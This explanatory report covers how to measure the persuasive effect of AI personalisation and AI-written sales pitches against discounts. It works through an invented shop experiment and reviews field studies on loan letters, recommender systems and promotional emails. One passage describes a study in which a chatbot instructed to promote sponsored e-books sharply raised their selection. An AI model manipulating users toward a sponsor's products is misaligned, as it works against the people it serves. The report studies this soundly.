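# Measuring how much persuasive power AI adds over discounts and generic promotions

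## What it means for AI to add persuasive power

Companies that sell online use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict what each customer is likely to choose. They use these predictions to decide which products to show, who gets a coupon and, now that language models can hold a conversation, what to say. Merchants have long influenced purchases with conventional levers, which require no predictions about individuals, such as price cuts, coupons for everyone, standard advertisements and good shelf placement. The persuasive power that AI adds is the change in customers' choices when a company uses it, beyond what conventional levers would have achieved anyway. The tools for measuring this change come from the statistics of experiments and a century of economic writing on advertising.

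A hypothetical shop sells every product for £50, with a margin of £20. It randomly assigns 40,000 visitors to four groups of 10,000. Two groups see a generic list of popular products, which is the same for everyone. The other two see a personalised list, which software picks for each visitor using their data. Within each pair, one group pays full price and the other gets 10% off.

| Share of visitors who buy | Full price | 10% off |
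|---|---|---|
| Generic list | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Personalised list | 4.6% | 5.8% |

This is a factorial experiment because it randomises two factors independently. At full price, the personalised list raises the purchase rate by 0.6 percentage points (pp). We treat the figures here as exact, although results from real groups of this size would include sampling noise.

### The incremental effect

For a visitor who pays full price, let $Y_i(1)$ be what she would do after seeing the personalised list and $Y_i(0)$ what she would do after seeing the generic one, with 1 for buying and 0 for not buying. These are her two potential outcomes, and the incremental effect of personalisation on her is the difference, $Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$. She sees only one list, so we can observe at most one of the two outcomes. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, quote the statistician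 Paul Holland, who called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". The 460 purchases in the personalised group are therefore a poor measure of what personalisation did, because most of those buyers would have bought from the generic list too, and we cannot identify the ones who would not.

What an experiment can recover is the average over the group, the average treatment effect:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\bigr)$$

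Random assignment makes this possible. Suppose the shop randomly selects $N_t$ of its $N$ visitors to see the personalised list, and let $W_i$ equal 1 for those selected. The purchase rate in that group is $\frac{1}{N_t}\sum W_i Y_i(1)$. Every visitor has the same chance, $N_t/N$, of being in the group, whatever her potential outcomes are. Averaged over all possible draws, the group's purchase rate therefore equals $\frac{1}{N}\sum Y_i(1)$, the rate the shop would see if everyone got the personalised list. By the same argument, the other group's rate averages $\frac{1}{N}\sum Y_i(0)$, so the difference between the two groups' rates averages $\tau$. This result does not depend on why people buy. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) gives the key condition as $W_i \perp (Y_i(0), Y_i(1))$, which means that the list a visitor gets is independent of how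 she would respond to either one.

A recommendation system breaks that condition by design, because it shows products to the people most likely to want them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the problem with a statistical model of viewing on Netflix. It compares how likely a user is to watch a title the service recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. Prior taste accounted for 51.3% of the gap. Another 6.8% came from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9% came from targeting recommendations at people whom they influenced more than average. Attributing the entire gap to the recommendation would therefore overstate its effect about twofold.

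Even a perfect lottery has two limits. First, the argument assumes that one visitor's purchase does not depend on which list other visitors saw. If visitors who saw the personalised list buy the last fifty lamps in stock, the generic group cannot buy them, and the difference between the groups exaggerates the gain. Second, $\tau$ is a net figure. An effect of 0.6 pp means 60 more purchases per 10,000 visitors, which could be 60 people won over and none lost, or 200 won over and 140 put off. Purchase counts cannot show which happened, because that would require observing both potential outcomes for the same person.

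### Predicting, choosing and composing

"AI" covers at least three jobs in this setting, and a headline number often mixes them.

One way AI can add persuasive power is by predicting who will respond to a promotion. This differs from predicting who will buy, because a coupon is wasted on a customer who is almost certain to buy at full price. The useful prediction is the promotion's incremental effect on people with given characteristics, which marketers call uplift. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) reports an experiment in which a company split more than 20 million customers at random and let an algorithm set the discounts for half of them. Revenue per user rose by 4.5%. The algorithm gave big discounts to customers who needed a reason to buy and small ones to customers who were going to buy anyway. Price cuts still persuaded these customers, and the AI decided how large a cut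 each of them got.

The personalised list in the invented shop determines what customers see. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a real counterpart at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where 95% of customers saw the company's recommender and 5% saw a list based on popularity. The recommender led to more searching and more clicks, and it made a purchase more likely without anyone having to argue with the customer.

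Composing the argument is the newest of the three, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) separates its effect from that of choosing. Participants picked an e-book from a large catalogue in which the researchers had labelled a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, without showing participants the labels. Picking at random would have led to a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When a chatbot placed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one. When the same chatbot, in the same interface, was instructed to persuade, 61.2% did. Placement therefore added at most about 7 percentage points, and the instruction to persuade added another 34.4. The separation may be imperfect, since a chatbot instructed to persuade may also search more thoroughly for a sponsored title that suits the participant.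 It still isolates the effect of the argument much better than comparing a persuasive chatbot with no chatbot.

The distinction matters because each job needs a different conventional baseline. Targeted coupons should be compared with a coupon for everyone, personalised lists with a bestseller list, and tailored sales pitches with a good standard pitch. The e-book experiment instead compared tailored pitches with neutral descriptions, so the 34.4 points combine the effect of having any pitch with the effect of a machine writing a new one for each reader.

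### Informing, matching and persuading

The personalised list could have produced its 60 extra purchases in three ways. It may have shown visitors products they had not known about (informing), shown each visitor the item that best suited her existing tastes (matching), or made her want something she would otherwise not have wanted (persuading, in the narrow sense). Economists often define persuasion more broadly. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, count any message from a sender with a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, whether or not it carries information, but exclude monetary incentives. By that definition, all three ways count as persuasion, but a discount does not. "Persuasive power" is easiest to measure in this broad sense because a sales experiment measures the combined effect of all three.

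For the buyer, though, how advertising works matters more than the sum. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) describes how economists' judgments of advertising have depended on how they thought it worked. If advertising changes tastes and makes products seem more different than they are, buyers become less sensitive to price, and prices rise. If it informs buyers, they find cheaper and better products with less effort, and sellers have to compete harder. In a third view, advertising adds something people value to the product itself, such as prestige, without changing tastes or needing to inform. The same 60 purchases could therefore help or harm customers, depending on the view.

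Sales figures rarely show whether an advertisement informed buyers or directly increased their desire for the product, because an extra purchase is recorded the same way in either case. Anand and Shachar (2011), in *Advertising, the matchmaker*, call the two effects apparently "observationally equivalent". Where researchers can separate them, they do so by looking at who responds. Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, reasoned that information should mainly influence people who have never tried a product, while prestige should also influence people who have already tried it. He tested this on a new brand of yogurt and found that the advertisements mostly influenced people who had not tried it.

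Anand and Shachar looked for a different sign, whether advertising puts off the people a product does not suit. Information about the product can do this, but a message that only stirred up desire would not be expected to. Using data on a week of American television viewing in 1995, they estimated that a single preview for a show cut the probability that a poorly matched viewer would watch it from 0.355 to 0.184. This is a real example of the pattern in the invented shop, where 200 people were won over and 140 put off, and it means that a small net effect can hide a good deal of useful matching.

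Both tests rely on detailed records of individuals and a good deal of modelling, and both have weaknesses. DellaVigna and Gentzkow point out that a feature of an advertisement that seems to contain no information may still signal quality, or change what people believe by steering their attention.

Generative AI makes the separation harder because it can inform and flatter in the same sentence. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed seven experiments in which a large cross-border online retailer added generative AI to parts of its business while prices stayed the same. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. Its answers may have worked because they gave shoppers facts they lacked, or because they were polished and prompt. The researchers state that their data cannot separate these explanations, and the company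 did not release the conversations. Inexperienced customers responded more across the experiments, which by Ackerberg's reasoning would point to information. But Fang and colleagues suggest that these customers may also be the most easily swayed by attractive wording, so the yogurt test does not clearly separate information from persuasion here.

It can also be unclear whether people bought something different or bought more, but an experiment can resolve this if it is designed to. Salvi and colleagues let each participant trade the chosen book for one dollar. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across conditions, with no statistically significant differences. The persuading chatbot had a large effect on which book people picked, but no detectable effect on whether they valued it above a dollar. That result is very valuable to the publisher of a sponsored book, but it might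 be worth nothing to the shop as a whole unless sponsors pay for it.

### Four comparisons

A claim that "AI adds X" is incomplete unless it states what the AI was compared with. Four comparisons are common, and they give different results in the invented shop.

The easiest baseline to beat is no intervention at all. Suppose that a fifth group of visitors had seen no list and bought at a rate of 3.5%. The personalised list would then have added 1.1 pp, but 0.5 pp of that would have come from showing any list. The 16.3% for the retailer's chatbot comes from a similar comparison, because shoppers in the control group who asked a question got only an automatic notice that no customer service was available. The result therefore mixes the benefit of a machine's answer with the benefit of any answer. Fang and colleagues found gains of roughly 2–3% where the retailer already had something in place,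 such as product descriptions written by people or a basic translation of search terms.

A harder test compares AI with the best uniform policy, the best rule that treats everyone alike. If the generic list is the best single list the shop could show, AI adds the 0.6 pp from before. Zielnicki and colleagues' estimates for Netflix show how much the choice of comparison matters. Their model estimates that replacing the current recommender with random suggestions would cut engagement by 16%, and replacing it with a popularity ranking would cut it by 12%. Going back to matrix factorisation, the personalisation method Netflix used about ten years earlier, would cut it by only 4%. The effect of personalisation is the 12%, since the 4% measures a decade of progress in algorithms.

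AI can also compete directly with a discount. In the invented shop it loses on sales: 4.6% of visitors buy from the personalised list at full price, against 5.5% from the generic list with 10% off. A more informative way to put the comparison is to ask how large a discount would have had the same effect as the list. This is its price equivalent. Ten per cent off adds 1.5 pp, so if the response to price is linear, each 1% off adds 0.15 pp, and the list's 0.6 pp equals a discount of

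$$\frac{0.6}{0.15} = 4\%,$$

or £2 on a £50 item. Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, in *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010), priced the design of a loan offer in this way, as a cut in the interest rate. In the yogurt study, as DellaVigna and Gentzkow report it, one more advertisement a week had the effect of a 10-cent price cut on households new to the brand, and about a fifth of that on experienced ones.

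The 4% estimate assumes that shoppers' response rises linearly with the size of the discount. If shoppers barely notice small discounts and start to respond at around 8%, the list is worth more than a 4% discount. It is worth less if a sale tag brings most of the response regardless of the discount's size. Only an experiment with several price levels can show how response changes with the discount.

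Researchers have another common yardstick, the persuasion rate, which estimates the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and were not already going to comply. DellaVigna and Gentzkow compute it as

$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T-y_C}{e_T-e_C}\times\frac{1}{1-y_0}$$

where $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares who act in the treated and control groups, $e_T$ and $e_C$ the shares who receive the message, and $y_0$ the share who would act without it. In their example, mailers raise turnout in an election by a single point, but only 10% of the treated group received one and 80% would have voted regardless, so the persuasion rate is 50%. For the personalised list, with the generic list as the baseline, it is about 0.6%. The measure is good for comparing messages across very different settings. But no price enters the formula, so it cannot show whether a coupon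 would have done more.

The last comparison adds AI personalisation to a discount. With 10% off already in place, personalisation raises the purchase rate from 5.5% to 5.8%. This gain of 0.3 pp is half of what personalisation adds at full price. Adding the two separate effects would have given a rate of 6.1%. One plausible reason for the shortfall is that the discount and personalisation persuade the same undecided visitors. For a shop that runs sales all year, 0.3 pp is the relevant figure, and an experiment at full price would have overestimated the gain by a factor of two.

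Only the factorial design yields all of this at once. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, define the design's effects in terms of potential outcomes and prove that random assignment gives unbiased estimates of them. They define the main effect of personalisation as its average effect across both price levels, which is 0.45 pp here. The interaction is half the difference between its effect with the discount and its effect without, which is −0.15 pp here. Many writers don't halve the difference and would report −0.3 pp. Reporting the main effect alone can mislead, because personalisation adds 0.6 pp at full price but only 0.3 pp with the discount.

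All these comparisons concern sales, and a shop cares about profit. The average outcome that a policy would produce if the shop applied it to everyone is its policy value. Per 10,000 visitors, and leaving aside what the software costs, the four groups bring in:

| Policy | Purchases | Margin per item | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic list, full price | 400 | £20 | £8,000 |
| Personalised list, full price | 460 | £20 | £9,200 |
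| Generic list, 10% off | 550 | £15 | £8,250 |
| Personalised list, 10% off | 580 | £15 | £8,700 |

Personalisation earns more profit than the discount, even though it sells less. Ten per cent off brings in 150 extra purchases worth £2,250, but it also gives £5 each to 400 people who would have paid full price, which costs £2,000. The personalised list has no such cost, and adding the discount to it lowers profit by £500.

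The profit figures also show why the "best uniform policy" has to be chosen carefully, since a discount for everyone is a uniform policy too. Personalisation gains £1,200 over the generic list at full price, but £950 over a 10% discount for everyone. If the response to price is linear, the most profitable discount is about 7%, which would bring in about £8,330 in profit and reduce the gain from personalisation to roughly £870. A company that tests its AI against a badly chosen price will credit the AI with part of what better pricing could have earned.

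The ranking also depends on the margin, so it is not a general result about personalisation. If each £50 item earned £31 or more at full price, as a digital product easily might, the 10% discount would be the more profitable of the two at the same purchase rates.

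## Experiments that vary the message and the price together

To measure the effects of a message and a discount on the same scale, a company needs an experiment that varies the two independently. *Field Experiments in Marketing* (Simester, 2015) traces such experiments back to grocery-store trials in the 1970s that varied prices, newspaper advertisements and displays. Ordinary sales records are a poor substitute because, as *Price promotions, beneficiary framing, and mental accounting* (Fisher et al., 2023) points out, companies often change the design of a promotion and the size of the offer at the same time. If a shop sends its best-written email only with its deepest discount, it cannot tell from its sales which of the two brought in the buyers.

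### The loan-mailing experiment

The fullest example is an experiment that Bertrand and colleagues ran with a South African consumer lender. In September and October 2003, the lender wrote to 53,194 former clients and offered each a new loan. All of them had borrowed from the lender in the past two years, but not in the past six months. The lender's clients were the working poor. The median loan was 1,000 rand (about $150), most loans ran for four months, and the standard interest rate was between 7.75% and 11.75% a month, depending on the client's risk.

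The lender drew each client's interest rate at random, from 3.25% a month up to the standard rate for that client's risk category. Almost all the offers (97%) were below the standard rate, by 3.1 points a month on average. It also drew a deadline of roughly two, four or six weeks, and it varied eight features of the letter:

- a photograph of a smiling man or woman, who might or might not match the client's race and gender
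- a table with one example loan or four
- the interest rate in that table, or only the monthly payments
- a suggested use for the money
- a comparison with a competitor's rate
- a prize draw for mobile phones
- a line saying that staff spoke the client's language
- a description of the rate as "special" or "low"

Branch staff had instructions to ignore the letters, and the computer system already had each client's rate, so the letters could work only by influencing the clients themselves.

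In all, 8.5% of clients applied before their deadline. Each percentage point off the monthly rate raised that share by 0.29 percentage points. Three features of the letter each raised it by a statistically significant 0.57 to 0.68 percentage points: showing one example loan instead of four, showing a woman's photograph instead of a man's, and suggesting no particular use for the money. Each did about as much as cutting the monthly rate by two points, or a quarter of the average offered rate of 7.93%. On a four-month loan of 1,000 rand, that cut would save the client 80 rand, or about $11.

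These clients already knew the lender, and two of the three successful changes removed information from the letter. Bertrand and colleagues therefore think the letters persuaded people more than they informed them.

The evidence for these effects is weaker than the headline suggests. A joint test of all the content variables gives a p-value of 0.07 for applications and 0.04 for loans obtained. There were 13 such variables, so one of them could easily look significant by chance. The sample was also small, as the researchers calculate that they would have needed more than 300,000 letters to detect a feature with the same effect as a one-point change in the interest rate.

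The successful features look as strong as a 25% price cut partly because the experiment was too small to detect anything weaker. With a standard error of about 0.28 pp, a feature had to show an effect of about 0.55 pp to count as significant, which equals the effect of cutting the interest rate by 1.9 points. A feature whose true effect was half that size could have reached significance only if chance had doubled its measured effect.

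The deadline seemed to matter more than content or price, but much of its apparent effect may come from how applications were counted. Two extra weeks raised applications by about 3 percentage points, as much as a rate cut of ten points. However, an application counted only if it came before the client's own deadline, so clients with longer deadlines had more time to apply and be counted. When the researchers compared everyone over the same periods, they found no significant effect of the deadline, either in the first two weeks or afterwards.

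### Choosing the generic message

Bertrand and colleagues chose most of the features from the psychological literature, and they describe their success at predicting the results as modest. They had expected the three successful features to work, but they had also expected clients to respond to photographs of people of their own race or gender and to a comparison with competitors' rates, and they detected no effect of either. The lender favoured the line about speaking the client's language and insisted that most eligible clients receive it. The line's estimated effect on applications was negative but not statistically significant.

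So neither academic theory nor commercial experience was a reliable guide to the best letter. A marketing department's existing message, the obvious baseline for comparison with AI, may therefore fall short of the best generic message. A mediocre message would exaggerate AI's advantage, just as a badly chosen price does, and a better one might raise applications a lot. Adding the effects of the three successful features suggests that a single letter with all three, sent to everyone, would raise applications by 1.84 pp over a letter with none of them. This is probably too high, because chance helped to select the three features and their effects may overlap.

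To find a strong generic baseline, researchers can test many generic messages, pick the winner and measure it again on new customers, because the winner's first result will usually overstate its effect. If an AI writes and tests a hundred messages, the baseline should have had similar testing. Otherwise the comparison partly measures the value of testing. Even a well-chosen baseline may not stay strong, because the effects of marketing actions vary widely across campaigns, across consumers and over time (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026).

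### Computing a price equivalent

With $\hat m$ for the estimated effect of showing one example loan and $\hat d$ for that of one point off the monthly rate, the price equivalent is

$$\frac{\hat m}{\hat d}=\frac{0.68}{0.29}\approx 2.3 \text{ points off the monthly rate.}$$

Both numbers are estimates, so the ratio inherits the error in each. Fieller's method, a standard way to get an interval for a ratio, goes through the candidate values $r$ one by one. If the message were really worth $r$ units of discount, then $m - rd$ would be zero. The 95% interval contains every $r$ for which the data are compatible with that:

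$$(\hat m - r\hat d)^2 \le 1.96^2\,(s_m^2 + r^2 s_d^2),$$

where $s_m$ and $s_d$ are the standard errors. A further term would allow for correlation between the two estimates, but it should be close to zero here because the lender randomised content and price independently. Bertrand and colleagues give only point estimates of the price equivalents. Applying the formula to their standard errors gives these intervals:

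| Feature of the letter | Effect on applications (standard error) | Price equivalent, in points off the monthly rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example loan instead of four | +0.68 pp (0.28) | 2.3 | 0.4 to 4.8 |
| No particular use suggested | +0.59 pp (0.29) | 2.0 | 0.1 to 4.5 |
| Photograph of a woman instead of a man | +0.57 pp (0.26) | 2.0 | 0.2 to 4.2 |
| Comparison with a competitor's rate | −0.02 pp (0.31) | −0.1 | −2.3 to 2.1 |
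| "We speak your language" | −0.43 pp (0.36) | −1.5 | −4.3 to 1.0 |

The letter with one example loan had an estimated effect equal to about a 25% price cut, but the plausible range is 6% to 61%. The estimates for the unsuccessful features are just as uncertain. The comparison with a competitor's rate had no apparent effect, but the data do not exclude a value of two points, which is what the successful features seem to be worth.

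The researchers measured this price effect fairly well, at nearly six times its standard error. When customers barely respond to price, or the experiment hardly varies it, $\hat d$ may be close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. Suppose the standard error of the price effect had been 0.15 pp instead of 0.05. The estimate for one example loan would still be 2.3 points, but its interval would have no upper limit, so any discount above about 0.4 points would be consistent with the data. The delta method, a common shortcut that treats the ratio as roughly normally distributed, would hide this problem by still giving a finite interval, from −0.7 to 5.4.

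*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) reports an extreme case of price insensitivity among AI models that shop on a user's behalf. The experiment showed each model two matched products, added a sales line to one and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Nova Micro, a small model, kept choosing a favourably described product at more than double the price. But when two products were identical and one cost 10% more, it picked the more expensive one 44% of the time, against 1% for GPT-4o. Because Nova Micro barely responded to price, price increases couldn't measure how strongly the sales line influenced it.

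The same experiment shows why dividing every message effect by one average price effect can mislead. GPT-4o chose a product marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time at equal prices, but abandoned it when it cost 1.6% more. When one product had the line "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time at equal prices, but still preferred it at premiums of up to 22%. Dividing both effects by the same number would have ranked the stock message higher, even though GPT-4o accepted a much larger premium with the other message. These results come from language models making artificial choices, so they are weak evidence about people. But the same reversal could occur with human customers if one message mostly persuades bargain hunters and another persuades people who care less about price.

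### Why a price equivalent does not travel

A message's price equivalent can differ between customers because they respond differently to the message, to the price, or to both. In the loan experiment, the woman's photograph had the same effect as cutting the interest rate by 3.2 points among men and 0.9 points among women. The photograph raised men's response by 0.79 percentage points and women's by 0.32, while each one-point rate cut raised men's response by 0.25 percentage points and women's by 0.34. If men had been as sensitive to price as women, the photograph would have been equivalent to a 2.3-point cut for them. The estimates for women are too imprecise to establish a real difference between the sexes, but the same calculation applies to any two groups of customers.

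A message's discount equivalent also depends on the range of prices tested. Nearly all the offers were discounts, and clients responded only mildly to them, with a 10% lower rate raising applications by about 2.8%. Clients were far more sensitive to rates above the lender's standard ones, which it had tried in a small pilot. A letter worth two points of discount would therefore offset a much smaller increase above the standard rate. The ten-point equivalent for the deadline exceeds the average rate on offer, so a lender could not cut that rate by ten points without paying people to borrow.

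The estimated value of a message also depends on which outcome the company measures. Showing one example loan in the letter increased applications as much as a 2.3-point cut in the interest rate, but it increased the amount lent per letter only as much as a cut of about half a point, and the second estimate is very imprecise. Taken together, the variations in the letters' content had no statistically significant effect on the amount lent, whereas lower interest rates clearly increased it.

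### Discounts and wording in promotional emails

Few companies randomise each part of a message separately. In *Estimating Marketing Component Effects*, Ellickson, Kar and Reeder (2023) tried to estimate each part's effect from ordinary promotional emails. An online clothing retailer had sent 34 different emails to 1.3 million customers over two months in 2015, choosing the recipients by their past behaviour. The researchers knew the 15 customer characteristics the retailer had used, and they modelled each customer's chance of getting each email and likely response to it. They used both models to correct for the targeting, then split the differences between emails into the effects of the words and offers in the subject lines.

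They found that the effect of a discount depended on the email's wording. Increasing the discount by ten percentage points raised the share of recipients who bought by about 0.2 percentage points when the email announced a clearance, but lowered it by 0.03 percentage points when the email named a particular product. If that is right, the retailer can't use a single price effect to convert the effect of other changes to the email into an equivalent discount, because the result would be positive with one wording and negative with the other.

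Ellickson and colleagues also compared personalisation, such as mentioning the customer's birthday, with a cash rebate. Personalisation raised spending by about 11 cents per email sent, and the rebate raised it by 15 cents. Personalisation did better than the rebate among the retailer's more engaged customers (30 cents against 21), but it reduced spending by 7 cents among the less engaged, while the rebate added 8. A birthday greeting is very different from an AI-written pitch, but the split suggests that an average effect could hide large differences between customers.

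I would not lean heavily on these numbers.

The researchers estimated 18 component effects from only 33 comparisons between emails. Just two emails were personalised, so the effect of anything else unusual about those two could be mistaken for an effect of personalisation. Some of the estimated effect sizes are also hard to believe. In one comparison, raising a clearance discount from 20% to 30% appears to add 0.91 percentage points to the purchase rate, although the rate was no higher than 0.21% in either group. The direction of that result is more plausible than its size. The smaller discount did better in the raw figures, but the retailer had sent that discount to its keenest customers.

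### Discounts that also work as advertising

An emailed discount reminds customers that the shop exists, but the price equivalent treats it as a pure change in price. In *Effects of Targeted Promotions*, Sahni, Zou and Chintagunta (2014) separated some of this reminder effect from redemptions, using experiments in which a large online ticket marketplace chose at random who received its offers. The published version, *Do Targeted Discount Offers Serve as Advertising?*, covers 70 such experiments. The offers increased spending, but 90% of the increase did not come from redemptions. Customers spent more on kinds of tickets that the offer did not cover, and they spent $1.55 more in the week after it expired.

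Price may explain more than a tenth of the effect, since some people may have come for the discount and then bought something else. But a lower price doesn't easily explain spending that continues after a discount has ended.

This can distort a price equivalent considerably. Suppose the shop from the previous section emails a 10% discount, compares the recipients with people who got no email, and finds 1.5 pp more purchases. By the earlier calculation, a personalised list that adds 0.6 pp is worth a 4% discount. But if an email without a discount would also have added 0.6 pp, the price cut accounts for only 0.9 pp, and the same list is worth a 6.7% discount. The loan experiment avoids this problem because every client received a letter and only the rate in it differed.

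### Crossing AI with a discount

The most direct test of what AI adds would randomise a discount and an AI-written message (or a personalised recommendation) independently and record what people bought. No published trial appears to have done this, and each existing study lacks part of the design.

Walton College's *How'd That Get in My Cart?* describes the closest experiment, which used a simulated online bookstore. The researchers combined different kinds of recommendation with no discount, an ordinary discount or a discount on a bundle. This factorial design suits the question, but the shoppers came from a consumer panel and the store was not real. The recommendations also appealed to what other customers liked, which requires no prediction about the individual shopper.

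Field studies record real purchases but don't vary the price independently of the message. *Customer Choice Models versus Machine Learning* (2022) compares two ways of choosing six products to show each customer on Alibaba, an online marketplace. All the customers had already received discount coupons, so the comparison can show which system works better with a coupon, but not how either would do without one. *Is It Beneficial to Recommend Differently Priced Products?* reports a field experiment in which people were less likely to buy a recommended product if its price differed from that of the product they were viewing. Those price differences were between products, whereas a discount changes the price of the same product.

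Studies of newer AI systems leave the same gap. Fang and colleagues studied a retailer that held its prices fixed, and the algorithm in *Personalized Promotions in Practice* influenced customers only through the discount. Salvi and colleagues offered a one-dollar swap, but a single price cannot show how demand responds to price.

One obstacle is that these experiments need large samples. In the invented shop, the discount reduced the gain from personalisation by 0.3 percentage points. With 10,000 visitors in each group, the standard error of that estimate would be 0.43 points, larger than the reduction itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, the shop would need about 165,000 visitors per group, or 660,000 in total. Bertrand and colleagues did not estimate interactions between content and price, and they recommend larger experiments to do so. The personalised-promotions trial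 showed that large online companies have enough customers for such experiments.

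## Experiments that switch personalised recommendations on and off

Online shops can easily hide a row of recommended products from half of their visitors, so researchers have run many more randomised tests of recommender systems than of AI combined with discounts. Most of these tests vary only the recommendations and leave prices unchanged. Their results are hard to compare because some control groups saw no recommendations, some saw a list of popular products, and others saw recommendations from an older algorithm.

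Most of the shopping systems in these tests use collaborative filtering, which recommends products that people with similar histories have viewed or bought. One common version compares products instead of people. If many visitors who look at one dress also look at another, the second dress appears on the first one's page.

### No recommendations as the control

Li, Grahl and Hinz found one of the larger gains at an online bookshop, where they randomly varied whether visitors saw personalised recommendations (*How Do Recommender Systems Lead to Consumer Purchases?*). Those who did were 12.4% more likely to buy, and the value of their baskets was 1.7% higher. In the invented shop, that increase in buying would raise the purchase rate from 4.0% to about 4.5%. Visitors who saw recommendations also considered more books and looked at each one more closely. The researchers attribute much of the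 gain to these two changes, especially the first, but this explanation is less certain than the gain itself because the experiment randomised the recommendations, not the number of books visitors considered.

An American clothing retailer gained much less. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, by Wan, Kumar and Li, describes a nine-week trial on its website in spring 2015. Half of the visitors saw four recommended products beside each product they opened, and the website hid these from the other half. The researchers followed 573,665 shopping searches, each covering one visitor's browsing within one product type. With recommendations, 6.1% of searches ended in a purchase, compared with 6.0% without, a difference that is only just statistically significant.

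Recommendations also changed what people bought. Buyers who saw them paid about 40 cents less per product, roughly 1% of the average price of the products visitors looked at. Their purchases also suited their tastes better, by the researchers' measure. The price result is easier to trust, because Wan and colleagues built their measure of taste from the same similarity scores the algorithm used to choose recommendations. Visitors who click on recommended products will therefore tend to score well on it, whether or not the products suit them, although the similarity scores do predict purchases even among visitors who saw no recommendations.

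The system was also old and simple. It was a commercial IBM product that scored pairs of products using the previous 30 days of browsing and buying, giving most weight to how often people had viewed both in one session. It showed the four best matches from the same product category, so everyone who opened a given page on a given day saw the same four recommendations, whatever their own history. Switching it off shows what a row of related products was worth in 2015, but gives little evidence about the value of predicting what an individual wants.

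Results at other retailers fall between these two. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, studied more than 1.1 million customers of a large North American retailer. Some saw no recommendations, some saw what other viewers of the same product had also viewed, and some saw what its buyers had also bought. According to Wan and colleagues' summary of the published version, purchase-based recommendations raised sales volume by 5% and view-based ones by 0.8%. Jannach and Jugovac (2019), in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, review a field test of several algorithms in which the best one raised sales by 3.6% over no recommendations.

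All these gains combine the effect of any extra links on the page with the effect of choosing the links well. Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing strongly and weakly related recommendations, and concluded that easier navigation was not the main cause of the gains. But the algorithm had chosen both kinds, so the comparison can't show what effect four bestsellers would have had in the same place.

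Lee and Hosanagar's results suggest that a bestseller list would have produced some of the same sales. Both of their filters increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular ones more, so niche products lost market share. A bestseller list would have recommended some of the same popular products without using any data about the visitor. If the control group sees no recommendations, the measured gain from prediction includes those sales.

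### Reminders and discoveries

In *Retargeted versus Generic Product Recommendations*, Wan, Kumar and Li used the 2015 trial to compare recommendations of products a visitor had looked at on an earlier visit with recommendations of products new to the visitor. They call the first kind "retargeted" and the second "generic", although the same algorithm picked both. Their sample was 47,697 visitors who came to the site more than once.

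Which kind worked better depended on whether the visitor had already put a product of that type in her basket. Before she had, generic recommendations raised sales of the recommended products by about 60%, from a very low base. Afterwards, they had no detectable effect, while retargeted recommendations raised sales by roughly 30%. These percentages exaggerate the benefit to the shop, since a visitor may buy the recommended skirt instead of the one she was looking at. The researchers' simulations suggest that showing the right kind at each stage would raise total sales by up to 3%.

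The trial did not randomise which products a visitor had already seen, and people who have seen more products may also be keener to buy. Wan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 768 participants in an artificial shop, where they randomised the kind of recommendation shown on each product page. As in the trial, participants who had already put something in their baskets bought more of the retargeted products.

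If reminders work this well late in a purchase, a shop can get part of the gain from a list of recently viewed items, which uses data about the visitor but makes no predictions. The evidence for such lists is mixed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* describes a trial in which such a list had no statistically significant effect, while recommendations based on purchases raised both product views and sales.

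The 2015 data also show how clicks can overstate the effect of recommendations. Visitors went on to view a recommended product after 25% of page views when the website showed its recommendations, and still viewed one of the same products after 17% when it hid them. Crediting the system with the full 25%, rather than the 8-point difference, would overstate its effect about threefold.

### A popularity list as the control

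In summer 2019, on a day without major promotions, Alibaba ran an experiment on 555,800 customers in which it switched off homepage personalisation for a randomly chosen group. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, analyses the results, and *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* covers the same experiment. Both groups got recommendations from the same collaborative-filtering algorithm, but for the group without personalisation it could not use the customer's characteristics or past behaviour, so it recommended whatever was popular at the time.

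Customers clicked on 4.5% of the products they saw on the homepage with personalisation and 1.1% without it, and homepage sales per customer were more than five times as high with personalisation. But customers who were shown popular products instead used the search bar more, and their extra purchases through search made up for 52.8% of the lost homepage sales.

| Sales per customer | Personalised homepage | Popular products |
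|---|---|---|
| Through homepage recommendations | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| Through search | about 9.1 | about 9.7 |
| Both together | about 10.5 | about 10.0 |

Yuan and colleagues report that, without personalisation, sales through search rose by 0.584 per customer and purchases through search rose by 6.4%. If both numbers describe the same increase, search sales with a personalised homepage were about 9.1 per customer. On this estimate, personalisation raised homepage sales by more than 400% but combined homepage and search sales by only about 5%, so measuring the homepage alone would greatly overstate the gain.

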